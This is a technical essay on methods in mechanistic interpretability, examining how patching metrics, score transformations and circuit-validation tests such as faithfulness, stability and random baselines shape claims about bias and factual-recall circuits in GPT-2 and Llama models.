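The metric also affects where an effect seems to occur. Zhang and Nanda extended their factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL from the subject's last token to every token position. They divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

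| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues had focused on the last token of the subject, corrupting the input with noise and measuring probability. With noise and the logit difference, the effects at the middle tokens add up to more than the effect at the last token. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Because the middle tokens' effects are summed, the last token may still be the most important single position. But how strongly the effect is concentrated there depends heavily on the metric.

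### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose a metric has these four outcomes for a component and the rest of the model: 0.1 when both are corrupted, 0.2 when only the component is clean, 0.2 when only the rest is clean, and 0.4 when both are clean. Treated as probabilities, they have an interaction (INT) of

$$0.4 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1.$$

The component adds 0.1 in corrupted surroundings and 0.2 in clean ones, so the rest of the model seems to amplify it. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction is

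$$\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.2 + \ln 0.1 = 0,$$

because the component doubles the probability in both cases. On the log-odds scale, it is 0.17.

Transforming the metric can also change the sign of an interaction. If the probability is 0.5 with neither intervention, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.95 with both, the interaction is −0.15 in probability, which looks like redundancy, but +0.17 in log-odds, which looks like cooperation.

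The curvature formula for INT explains why. In the result of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the function whose curvature matters runs from the residual stream to the metric, so the metric's own shape is part of it. Let $g(s,t)$ be the metric as the component and its bypass move from corrupted to clean, and let $\varphi$ convert the metric to another scale. Then

$$\frac{\partial^2 \varphi(g)}{\partial t\, \partial s} = \varphi'(g)\, \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial t\, \partial s} + \varphi''(g)\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial s}\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial t}.$$

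The first term is the original interaction, rescaled. The second appears whenever $\varphi$ is curved and both changes have an effect, even if the effects were additive before the transformation.

Softmax bends upwards at low probabilities and downwards at high ones. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, with no interaction on that scale, in a model that can only output "Mary" or "John". Starting from a logit difference of −6, the probability is 0.002 with neither head, 0.018 with either one alone and 0.119 with both, so the interaction is +0.086. Starting from 2, the probabilities are 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998, and the interaction is −0.086. A researcher who used probability would report that the heads cooperate on hard prompts and are redundant on easy ones, even though they have the same effect on the logit difference in both cases.

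Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the metric. If a component has an effect in corrupted surroundings and none in clean ones, no such transformation can make the two effects equal. If it helps in one and hurts in the other, it does so on every such scale for a single pair of prompts, though averages over many pairs can change sign. More often, a component helps in both but by different amounts, and how those amounts compare depends on the scale.

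A claim that two heads "work together" needs to state the scale used. For example, others can check the claim that "patching both lowers the logit difference by 0.4 more than the two single patches combined." The logit scale is useful because components' outputs add up on it, but a study of how often a model gives a harmful answer may have good reason to use probability.

### Ratios between continuations

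Yan and colleagues use a ratio in their bias experiments. For a prompt with a stereotyped continuation $x$ and an anti-stereotyped one $y$, the score is

$$\ell = \frac{\bar P(y)/\bar P(x)}{P(y)/P(x)} - 1,$$

where $\bar P$ is the patched run's probability and $P$ the original run's. If the continuations are single tokens, such as "he" and "she", then $\ln(1+\ell)$ is exactly the change in the logit difference. The score has the same strengths and blind spots, but exponentiated.

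The formula can also understate changes in longer continuations, because it uses the average probability of the tokens instead of the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.48. If a patch lowers the first to 0.002, the model becomes ten times less likely to produce the continuation, but the average falls by less than 1%. Yan and colleagues mention other possible averages, such as the geometric mean, which would reflect the change.

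Averaging such ratios over prompts can also mislead. If a patch doubles the ratio on one prompt and halves it on another, the scores are 1 and −0.5, and their mean of 0.25 suggests that the patch favours $y$. If the ratio were inverted, the mean would still be 0.25, but it would suggest that the patch favours $x$. The mean change in the logit difference is zero either way.

A mean of ratios also gives great weight to a few extreme prompts. This may explain why the learned mask's score on Llama-3.2-1B jumps from 0.477 with 30% of the heads to 2.449. The set has only 44 sentences, so a rise of 87 in one sentence's score would account for the whole jump. We can't tell from the published averages whether that happened.

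### The transformation 1/(1 + score)

The mask search minimises $1/(1+\ell)$ plus a penalty. Since $1+\ell$ is the patched ratio divided by the original ratio, $1/(1+\ell)$ is the original ratio divided by the patched ratio. A score of $\ell = 0$ becomes 1, a score of 1 becomes 0.5, and very high scores approach 0.

If we apply the transformation to the average over the whole dataset, it preserves the order of sets. A higher average always gives a lower transformed value, so the best set of a given size stays the best. The transformation does change the trade-off between the score and the penalty. In this table, the patched ratio doubles from each row to the next.

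| Score | Gain in score | Gain in $\ln(1+\ell)$ | Fall in $1/(1+\ell)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 9 to 19 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 999 to 1,999 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

Early improvements in the score therefore affect the search much more than later ones, which hardly count. With a penalty weight of $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, one of the paper's settings, each fully replaced component adds a penalty of 0.0001. At a score of 0, a component offsets this penalty by raising the score by about 0.0001. At 99, it has to raise the score by about 1. At 9,999, the transformed score is 0.0001, so no further component can offset its penalty, however much it raises the score. Above that point, dropping a component improves the search objective even if the ratio falls by half.

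Yan and colleagues transform the metric for two reasons. The ratio has no upper limit, so its gradients can become very large and disrupt the search. Raw metrics also differ in scale between tasks, and even between stages of one search, which makes it hard to choose a penalty weight. They report that the transformation made tuning more robust.

Both reasons are sensible, but the paper doesn't test the transformation separately. Its ablation study removes the two penalty terms, and its comparison with the older method of Davies and colleagues changes both the metric's form and the penalty. The transformed score stays between 0 and 1 only while the original score is positive, a condition the paper omits. The slope is $-1/(1+\ell)^2$, so a mask that pushes the ratio the wrong way can still produce large gradients. At a score of −0.9, for example, the transformed value is 10 and the slope is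 −100.

The logarithm of the ratio would be an obvious alternative. Each doubling of the ratio then adds the same amount, and for single-token continuations the metric reduces to the logit difference. The logarithm has no lower or upper limit, but its gradient grows much more slowly than that of the raw ratio.

### Transforming before or after averaging

The transformation preserves the best set only if it comes after the averaging. For example, if one set of components scores 0 and 98 on two prompts and another scores 9 on both, the first has the higher average, but transforming each score before averaging can rank the second higher.

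| | Scores 0 and 98 | Scores 9 and 9 | Better set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 49 | 9 | 0 and 98 |
| Transform of the mean | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 and 98 |
| Mean of the transforms | 0.505 | 0.10 | 9 and 9 |
| Mean of $\ln(1+\ell)$ | 2.298 | 2.303 | 9 and 9, barely |

Lower is better in the two middle rows. Transforming each prompt's result before averaging favours the set that works on both prompts. Transforming the mean instead favours the set that has an enormous effect on one prompt and none on the other. The set that works on both is more interesting for a claim about a general bias mechanism.

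The published algorithm falls in between because it computes the loss on small batches of prompts. The uneven set has a loss of 0.02 if both prompts above are in one batch, but an average loss of 0.505 if they are in separate batches. Batch size therefore affects how the search ranks sets, as well as its speed. Anyone repeating the search should keep the batch size fixed or check that the selected set doesn't depend on it.

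### Neuron scores in the millions

The choice of metric matters most for the neuron experiments. Yan and colleagues searched for neurons that affect gender bias, using the 2,873 profession sentences from Vig and colleagues. For "The nurse said that", the stereotyped continuation is "she", the alternative is "he", and the replacement activations come from "The man said that". The "neurons" here are the numbers in each MLP layer's output (1,024 per layer in GPT-2 medium), not the hidden neurons inside the layer.

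| Model | Top-k, up to 5% of neurons | Learned mask, up to 5% | Learned mask, up to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 84.71 | 146.40 | 8,654.82 |
| GPT-2 medium | 103.18 | $6.8 \times 10^7$ | $6.8 \times 10^7$ |
| GPT-2 XL | – | $1.9 \times 10^5$ | $6.6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | $1.1 \times 10^4$ | $2.5 \times 10^4$ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ |

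(The paper has no top-k results for the last three models.) Yan and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that their method is much better at finding critical neurons. They also call the score's almost exponential growth with the number of neurons a surprising non-linearity.

Much of that non-linearity comes from the scale. For GPT-2 small, the learned mask's scores at up to 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 15% of neurons are 47.54, 146.40, 1,320.25 and 8,654.82. Taking $\ln(1+\ell)$ of each score $\ell$ gives 3.9, 5.0, 7.2 and 9.1, which is close to a straight line when plotted against the percentage of neurons. Each additional group of neurons of the same size therefore adds a roughly similar amount to the logit difference, and exponentiation turns these steps into exponential growth. This is only a rough check, because the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. The top-k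 scores do level off on the logarithmic scale, so the learned mask's advantage is real by this metric.

To see what a score of $6.8 \times 10^7$ means, take the he-to-she ratio of about 0.138 that Vig and colleagues found for a GPT-2 model on the nurse prompt. If a patch multiplies the ratio by $6.8 \times 10^7$, then

$$\frac{\bar P(\text{he})}{\bar P(\text{she})} \approx 0.138 \times 6.8 \times 10^7 \approx 9.4 \times 10^6 .$$

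The probability of "he" can't exceed 1, so the probability of "she" is at most about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, or one in nine million. For the GPT-2 XL score of $6.6 \times 10^{11}$, the bound is about $1.1 \times 10^{-11}$. The two scores correspond to shifts of 18 and 27 in the logit difference, compared with 4.6 for the top-k score of 103.

The man prompt gives a score to compare against. When Vig and colleagues replaced the whole prompt with it, "she" still had a probability of 2.4%, and the ratio rose by a factor of about 95. Patching every activation with its value from the man prompt would therefore score about 94 on this example. The top-k result for GPT-2 medium is of the same order of magnitude. The learned mask's score is about 700,000 times as high, even though all its replacement activations come from runs in which "she" is a possible continuation.

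The size of the scores suggests that the patched model no longer behaves like either of the unpatched ones, but this is an inference because the paper doesn't give the probabilities behind the scores. The search may have found a combination of values, each ordinary by itself, that later layers never receive together, and the output may be broken in a way that happens to suppress "she" far more than "he". The ratio can't rule this out, because it would be just as high if "he" had a probability of 0.001 and nearly all the rest went to a punctuation mark. The selected neurons might instead include some that do carry gender information, and whose effects add up without the opposing neurons that normally limit them.

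The scores are also averages, so the extreme values may come from a few prompts. An average of $6.8 \times 10^7$ requires at least one prompt to score that high, and a single prompt scoring about $2 \times 10^{11}$ would produce it if the patch had no effect on the other 2,872.

The transformation adds to the doubt. A score of $6.8 \times 10^7$ becomes about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, far below the penalty for a single component at the weight discussed above. At that weight, reaching scores this high barely improves the search objective, so the difference between ten million and a hundred billion probably depends on where the search happened to stop. It is poor evidence that one model contains stronger bias neurons than another.

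### Scores that the printed formula cannot produce

The factual-recall experiments raise a more basic question. For prompts such as "The Space Needle lies in downtown", taken from the CounterFact dataset, Yan and colleagues print the metric as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\ell = P(\text{Seattle}) - \bar P(\text{Seattle}).$$

This difference can't exceed 1, but with up to 2.5% of the neurons in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, the reported scores are 2.35 for random selection, 5.72 for top-k and 15.63 for the learned mask. With up to 15% in GPT-2 small, the learned mask's score is 21,155.90. Percentage points wouldn't explain the results either, because the limit would then be 100 and top-k reaches 197.02 in GPT-2 small.

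The experiments must therefore have used another metric, perhaps a ratio like the one for gender bias. This is only a guess, but if the score were the original probability divided by the patched one, minus 1, then 21,155.90 would mean that the patch reduced the probability of the right answer to about 1/21,000 of its original value. It would be worth checking the published code or a later version of the paper for the actual metric before using these results. Until the metric is known, the scores can rank the methods, but their size has no clear meaning.

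### What to report

Computing several metrics costs almost nothing once the model has produced its logits. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping them all in one table, with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. For a score based on a ratio, the most useful additions are these:

- **The raw probabilities.** Give the probability of each continuation in the original, counterfactual and patched runs, along with the patched run's top prediction. These show whether the score rose because $y$ became likely or because $x$ became almost impossible.
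- **The distribution over prompts.** Give the median, some percentiles and the largest value, or plot all the scores. With extreme ratios, it is also worth stating how much of the mean comes from the top 1% of prompts.
- **The score under a second metric.** The mean change in the logit difference is a natural companion to a ratio, and KL divergence from both unpatched runs shows whether the patched output resembles either of them.
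- **The score of a complete replacement.** If patching the selected set has a far larger effect than changing the prompt itself, the patched activations need checking.

The methods section should also state any transformation, whether it comes before or after averaging, and the batch size. Computing log ratios directly from the logits is safer than dividing one tiny probability by another. If a set of neurons has a mean score of ten million but changes the median prompt's ratio by only 20%, the median better describes their effect on a typical sentence.

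## Testing the selected set

A high score shows that patching a set of components changes the output, but not that the rest of the model is unimportant, that every member of the set is needed, or that another search would find the same set. Each of these three claims needs its own test, and most of the tests require only more patched runs.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test their IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that later work still uses. Let $M$ be the set of all components, $C$ the selected set, and $F(X)$ the average value of the metric when the experimenter ablates everything outside $X$.

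- **Faithfulness.** The set alone performs like the full model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness.** The two still match after the same components are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of $C$, $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality.** Every member matters in some situation. For each $v$ in $C$ there is a subset $K$ of the other members for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

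Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, and a third head, D, has no effect on it. The metric is 1 when the model produces the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't.

| Selected set | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A, the model scores 1 and the set scores 0 | Yes |
| A, B | Yes | Yes | Yes: B matters once A is gone |
| A, B, D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never matters |

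Faithfulness alone can't detect the missing backup in the first row.

The IOI circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues checked completeness on a sample. Removing whole groups of heads, or random ones, mostly had similar effects on the circuit and the model. But a greedy search for the worst case found subsets whose removal affected the two very differently, and they acknowledged that the circuit was incomplete. Because a claim of completeness is only as strong as the search for counterexamples, a study should describe that search.

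Later studies often divide by the model's own response to the change of prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the ratio

$$\Phi = \frac{Y_C - Y(a')}{Y(a) - Y(a')},$$

where $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the metric in the clean and corrupted runs, and $Y_C$ is the metric on the clean prompt when everything outside the circuit has its corrupted activation. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full response.

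### Scores that depend on the ablation

Wang and colleagues got the IOI circuit's 87% by replacing the other heads' activations with means over sentences with three unrelated names, and by keeping each circuit head only at the token positions where it had a role. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead measured the drop of 1.44 by ablating the heads outside the circuit at every position, using activations from matched prompts. If their clean average was close to 3.56, the same 26 heads kept only about 60% of that average.

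In a systematic 2024 study, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores shift considerably with seemingly minor details of the ablation, such as the value inserted or whether the experimenter ablates components or the connections between them. They concluded that a score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. For example, if the inserted activations already encode that a name comes next, the circuit only has to supply the right name.

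In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits made of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They measured failure by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the search selected the same six edges. The circuit error was 0.69 in the version that used activations from corrupted prompts and 0.82 in the version that used averages for each token position. Since the edges were identical, the difference presumably comes from the inserted values.

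Faithfulness can also vary widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues had noticed this in circuits with good average scores, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the division in the formula for $\Phi$. Suppose the full model's response to the change of prompt is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.12. Then $\Phi$ is 6, which looks very poor, although the responses differ by only 0.10. On another prompt, the responses might be 0.80 and 0.60. Then $\Phi$ is 0.75, which looks much better, although the difference is twice as large.

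Wu and colleagues selected a separate circuit for every prompt in a subject–verb agreement task to rule out another explanation, that a circuit averaged over many prompts fits some of them badly. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, the distance of $\Phi$ from 1 was still about 20. It was 0.267 with only 31 edges and about 80 at some larger sizes. Across prompts, the worst ratios occurred where the model's own response was close to zero, while the absolute gap tended to grow with the response. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the extreme ratios as largely harmless. Reporting the gap in the metric's own units next to the ratio is sensible, as is dividing the average responses instead of averaging the ratios.

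### Comparison with random sets

A score of 0.95 means little until we know how an arbitrary set of the same size performs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and tested whether the reduced network still agreed with the original. In each test, every kept neuron had a 10% chance of receiving its activation from a different image. Neurons chosen for their high variance gave 99.0% agreement, and neurons chosen at random gave 95.4%, so even the random set would have passed a 90% threshold. When the chance of a swap was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9% for the high-variance set and 52.1% for the random set, so the harder test separated them much better.

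In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned such comparisons into formal hypothesis tests. Some of the tests check for ideal properties, for instance that the circuit performs as well as the full model and has no unnecessary parts. Others check only whether a circuit does better than randomly drawn ones. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand matched the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

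The basic calculation is simple. Draw $R$ random sets of the same size, and let $r$ be the number that score at least as well as the selected set. The p-value, the probability of such a good rank if the selected set were just another random draw, is

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{R + 1}.$$

When the selected set is compared with 1,000 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The comparison needs prompts that the search did not use. A search that maximises a score will nearly always find a set that beats random sets on the search's own prompts, so a p-value calculated from those prompts is misleading.

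Benchmarks with known circuits allow a more direct check. InterpBench, for example, contains small transformers trained to carry out a task through a prescribed circuit, so a researcher can count how many of that circuit's components a method finds. This can expose a method that fails even when a correct answer exists. Because the benchmark's designers built in the circuits, a method's success there doesn't establish that an ordinary language model has one compact circuit for a behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also includes ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows, so it again uses faithfulness to score methods on them.

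### New prompts and new settings

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of how much it would change if the experiment were repeated. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of members that two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Similarity ranges from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical sets, and it falls quickly as the sets share fewer edges. Two sets of ten edges have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight edges, and 5/15, or 0.33, if they share five.

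In the main experiment, they repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts. They also repeated it on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard similarity | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
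| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The last row leaves out subject–verb agreement, which had no paraphrases. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits for that task had errors of about 0.75, compared with about 0.20 for most greater-than circuits, so the error for paraphrases may be low partly because the tasks in that row were easier. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

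Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should, at minimum, have a mean similarity above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. Their own average similarity is well below 0.8.

Some of the instability comes from the effects themselves, which vary across prompts. In exact measurements of every edge in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. The faster gradient-based estimates often had standard deviations larger than their means. Small errors in the averages then determine which edges near the cutoff are included in the circuit.

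Changing the search settings had even stronger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version selected 28 edges and another selected 10. The two circuits shared three edges, giving a similarity of 0.086, where the maximum possible for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. Yet their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so two circuits with little overlap matched the model about equally well. On IOI, a circuit of nine edges shared one edge with a circuit of six. This is weaker evidence for rival explanations, because both circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

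Better estimates can reduce part of the problem. Integrated gradients multiply the metric's average slope over several steps by the total change in an activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change in that step, then add the results. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, and the slopes are 4 and 1. Integrated gradients give $\tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 1) \cdot 1 = 2.5$, while the new score is $4 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. The slope of 4 should not count, because the activation did not change in that step. In models up to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much when they were selected with the new score as with integrated gradients.

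Prompt wording is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them.

This need not conflict with the similarity of 0.799 under paraphrasing, because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and such circuits can stay stable while mixing several mechanisms. They also did not paraphrase the task on which Wu and colleagues found this split. A researcher can look for such a mixture by running the search separately for each template.

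A circuit found on one template may still work on another, even if the two templates' circuits overlap little, as the circuits for copying common and rare tokens did. But when Wu and colleagues patched a circuit found on one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, the model became more inclined to use singular ones.

They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping sparsity would force different templates to share a circuit. Overlap between the templates' circuits did rise with sparsity. On one of the coding tasks, however, overlap between circuits for *different* tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the increase may only mean that each component served more functions.

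### More than one circuit that fits

Instability, where the best circuit changes from sample to sample because the estimates are noisy, is easy to confuse with non-uniqueness, where several circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Using more prompts will eventually resolve the instability but not the non-uniqueness.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

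1. The researchers listed the network's subcircuits and kept those that computed XOR without error. There were many.
2. For each such circuit, they looked for logical operations that could describe its neurons. A single circuit had several consistent descriptions.
3. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. The network matched both algorithms perfectly.
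4. For each algorithm, they found several places in the network where it fitted equally well.

These explanations compete because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail. The experiment therefore shows that, at least in tiny networks, an explanation can pass the usual tests perfectly without being the only one that does. We can't infer from this how often the same thing happens in language models. A larger network allows more alternative explanations, but a varied set of prompts also rules out more of them.

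Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general point using equivalence classes, which are groups of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. Ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, and every circuit whose ablation has the same effect remains a candidate. New kinds of intervention can rule out some of these candidates, as the test with changed operations did in Davies and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

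### Checking the result while the test runs

Researchers rarely fix every detail of an evaluation in advance. They look at the score after a few hundred prompts and, if it is disappointing, continue or add prompts like the ones that failed. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample size chosen beforehand. Someone who looks repeatedly and stops at the first good result will overstate the score more than 5% of the time.

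Asiaee replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with a probability of at least 95%. The researcher may then stop at any point. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has the half-width

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests so far and $\delta$ is 0.05. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so each look uses up part of the permitted 5% risk of error. After 2,000 tests, the half-width is 0.070. The corresponding interval for a single planned look has a half-width of 0.030, so the freedom to look at any time more than doubles the uncertainty.

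A more efficient version is based on betting. For every possible average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method excludes any $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20. When scores vary little, this happens quickly for wrong values of $m$. On the IOI task, this method reduced the interval's half-width after 2,000 tests from 0.070 to about 0.005.

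Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 IOI heads in GPT-2 small by denoising each set and measuring what fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean logit differences this restored.

| Set | Average recovery | Tests needed to establish at least 0.90 | Tests needed to establish at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

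The certificates are statistically sound, but three heads pass almost as easily as thirteen. Name movers write the answer directly, so patching in their clean activations restores it whatever the earlier heads do. On prompts with three unrelated names, their separate denoising effects add up to 4.48, more than the whole clean logit difference. A precise estimate of the recovery score is therefore weak evidence about whether a set includes the heads that work out which name to avoid. Asiaee likewise writes that his method addresses estimation and leaves open whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

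Clipping the recovery score to the range from 0 to 1 can also inflate its average. If a patch fully restores the behaviour on half the prompts and pushes the output equally far the wrong way on the rest, the raw scores average 0, but the clipped scores average 0.5.

If the researcher concentrates on interventions that seem likely to fail, a plain average describes those interventions rather than the intended population. Asiaee corrects this with weights. If the new sampling rule picks an intervention twice as often as the original rule, that intervention counts half as much. To keep the weights from becoming too large, a fixed share of the tests still follows the original rule. The correction worked as intended, but targeted sampling typically needed more tests than ordinary sampling. In the digit network, the median number of tests needed to rule out a fidelity of 0.70 was 88 with ordinary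 sampling and 118 with a targeted rule that learned from past failures. Establishing a fidelity of 0.90 took 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the targeted rule.

Choosing the best of many candidates requires a separate correction. For a scan of 144 heads, the simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 144. This doesn't work well for a search over sets because there are so many possible sets. It is easier to finish the search and then test only the chosen set on prompts the search didn't use.

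### The bias heads under these tests

Yan and colleagues explain that their study differs from circuit analysis. They look for the components that most affect a score over a dataset, and there is no ground-truth circuit with which to compare the result. That rules out counting correctly identified components, but every other test above works without a known answer. For the heads that affect gender bias, the paper covers the following:

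| Test | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Random sets | The best of 1,000 at each size |
| Other search methods | Scores and overlap with the greedy and top-k sets |
| Best possible set | Only for a single component |
| Patching all heads | A line in a plot, without a stated value |
| Faithfulness, completeness, minimality | Nothing |
| Resampled or held-out sentences | Nothing |

The sets found by the learned mask had a Jaccard similarity of 0.64 with those from greedy selection and 0.44 with those from top-k. These figures apparently refer to 20% of GPT-2 small's heads on WinoBias, where the three methods scored 0.115, 0.116 and 0.111. For sets of 28 heads, a similarity of 0.64 means about 22 shared heads and six in each set that the other lacks. At 0.44, the sets share about 17. Two random sets of this size would have a similarity of about 0.11, so the methods agree far more than by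 chance, but nearly equal scores clearly don't require the same heads. (The paper also says that the learned and greedy sets differ in only three components. If each had three heads that the other lacked, the similarity would be 0.81, so the two statements can't both describe these sets.)

The results for single heads suggest why so many members are interchangeable.

| Model and dataset | Best single head | Best of 1,000 random sets, 20% of heads | Learned mask, 20% of heads |
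|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoGender | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.189 | 0.153 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.377 | 0.247 | 0.394 |

In three of the four cases, a single head achieves between 87% and 96% of the whole set's score. On WinoBias, the other 75 or so heads in GPT-2 medium's set together add only 0.017 to the score. Many of them could probably be replaced with other heads without much loss, and a minimality test would show which ones matter. The size of the set mostly reflects the limit the experimenter chose.

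A better random comparison would keep the best head in every random set and vary the others. Each set included a fifth of all heads, so about 200 of the 1,000 random sets should have contained that head. Yet in GPT-2 medium, none of them came near the head's own score on WinoBias. Either the other heads usually reduce its effect when so many are patched together, or the sampling differed from the description.

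Opposition between heads would fit the even split between components that raise the metric and components that lower it, which Yan and colleagues call the "half-half" rule. To see what happens when a search for the highest score keeps only one side, imagine six heads whose effects add up:

| Heads patched | Effects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best three | 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Other three | −0.01, −0.03, −0.04 | −0.08 |
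| All six | all of the above | 0.03 |

Patching all six heads raises the score by 0.03, which is the changed pronoun's combined effect through them. Patching only the best three raises it by 0.11, nearly four times as much, because the search left out the heads that lower the score. The selected set therefore exaggerates the effect it is supposed to explain. A set chosen to reproduce the effect of all the heads would need to include some that raise the score and some that lower it.

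We need the missing value for all heads to tell whether the selected heads exceeded the full effect in the real experiments, and by how much. Vig and colleagues found that ten well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of all 144. If the same holds here, the sets of 28 heads exceed the full effect, but probably not by much, since greedy selection's score on WinoBias rises only from 0.111 with 10% of the heads to 0.116 with 20%. For neurons, the excess is probably very large, because the scores are in the millions.

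The half-half rule needs checking. If most heads have effects close to zero, random variation between sentences will make about half of the effects positive and half negative, even if no head opposes the others. Confidence intervals for the individual effects would distinguish heads that oppose the others from heads whose sign is due to noise.

The missing stability test would be well worth running, since there are only 44 sentences. The learned mask took 1.56 minutes for GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, so repeating it on 100 bootstrap samples would take under three hours. Greedy selection would take about 25 days.

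### When a non-unique set is enough

Someone who wants to reduce gender bias may not care whether other heads would also work. In the XOR paper, Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or let people change it. Having several sets that work equally well is then an advantage, because the user can choose the one that damages other abilities least.

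This defence lowers the standard for the set, but a user who relies on an intervention still needs it to work on sentences that the search never saw, and the verb example shows that an intervention can backfire when the sentence changes. Low overlap between searches matters less here than a drop in the score on new prompts. For the bias heads, Yan and colleagues used only the development split of WinoBias, which also has a test split of 130 sentences. Patching the selected heads on the test sentences, and comparing the result with those from the best single head and a few hundred random sets, would show whether the larger set is worth using.

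## Saying what the selected heads and neurons mean

When researchers describe a set of heads or neurons they have tested, they often claim more than the experiments support. Papers on causal tracing make at least five different claims about such sets, sometimes within one sentence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Patching the set changes the metric | Patched runs on a stated sample of prompts with a stated replacement, and the size and spread of the effect |
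| 2. The set is necessary or sufficient under this contrast | Noising for necessity or denoising for sufficiency, with the state of the other components specified |
| 3. The set stores the information | Evidence that the information originates in these components and doesn't just pass through them, and that other locations do worse in the same test |
| 4. The set computes a named function | A stated algorithm that correctly predicts the model's output after many different patches |
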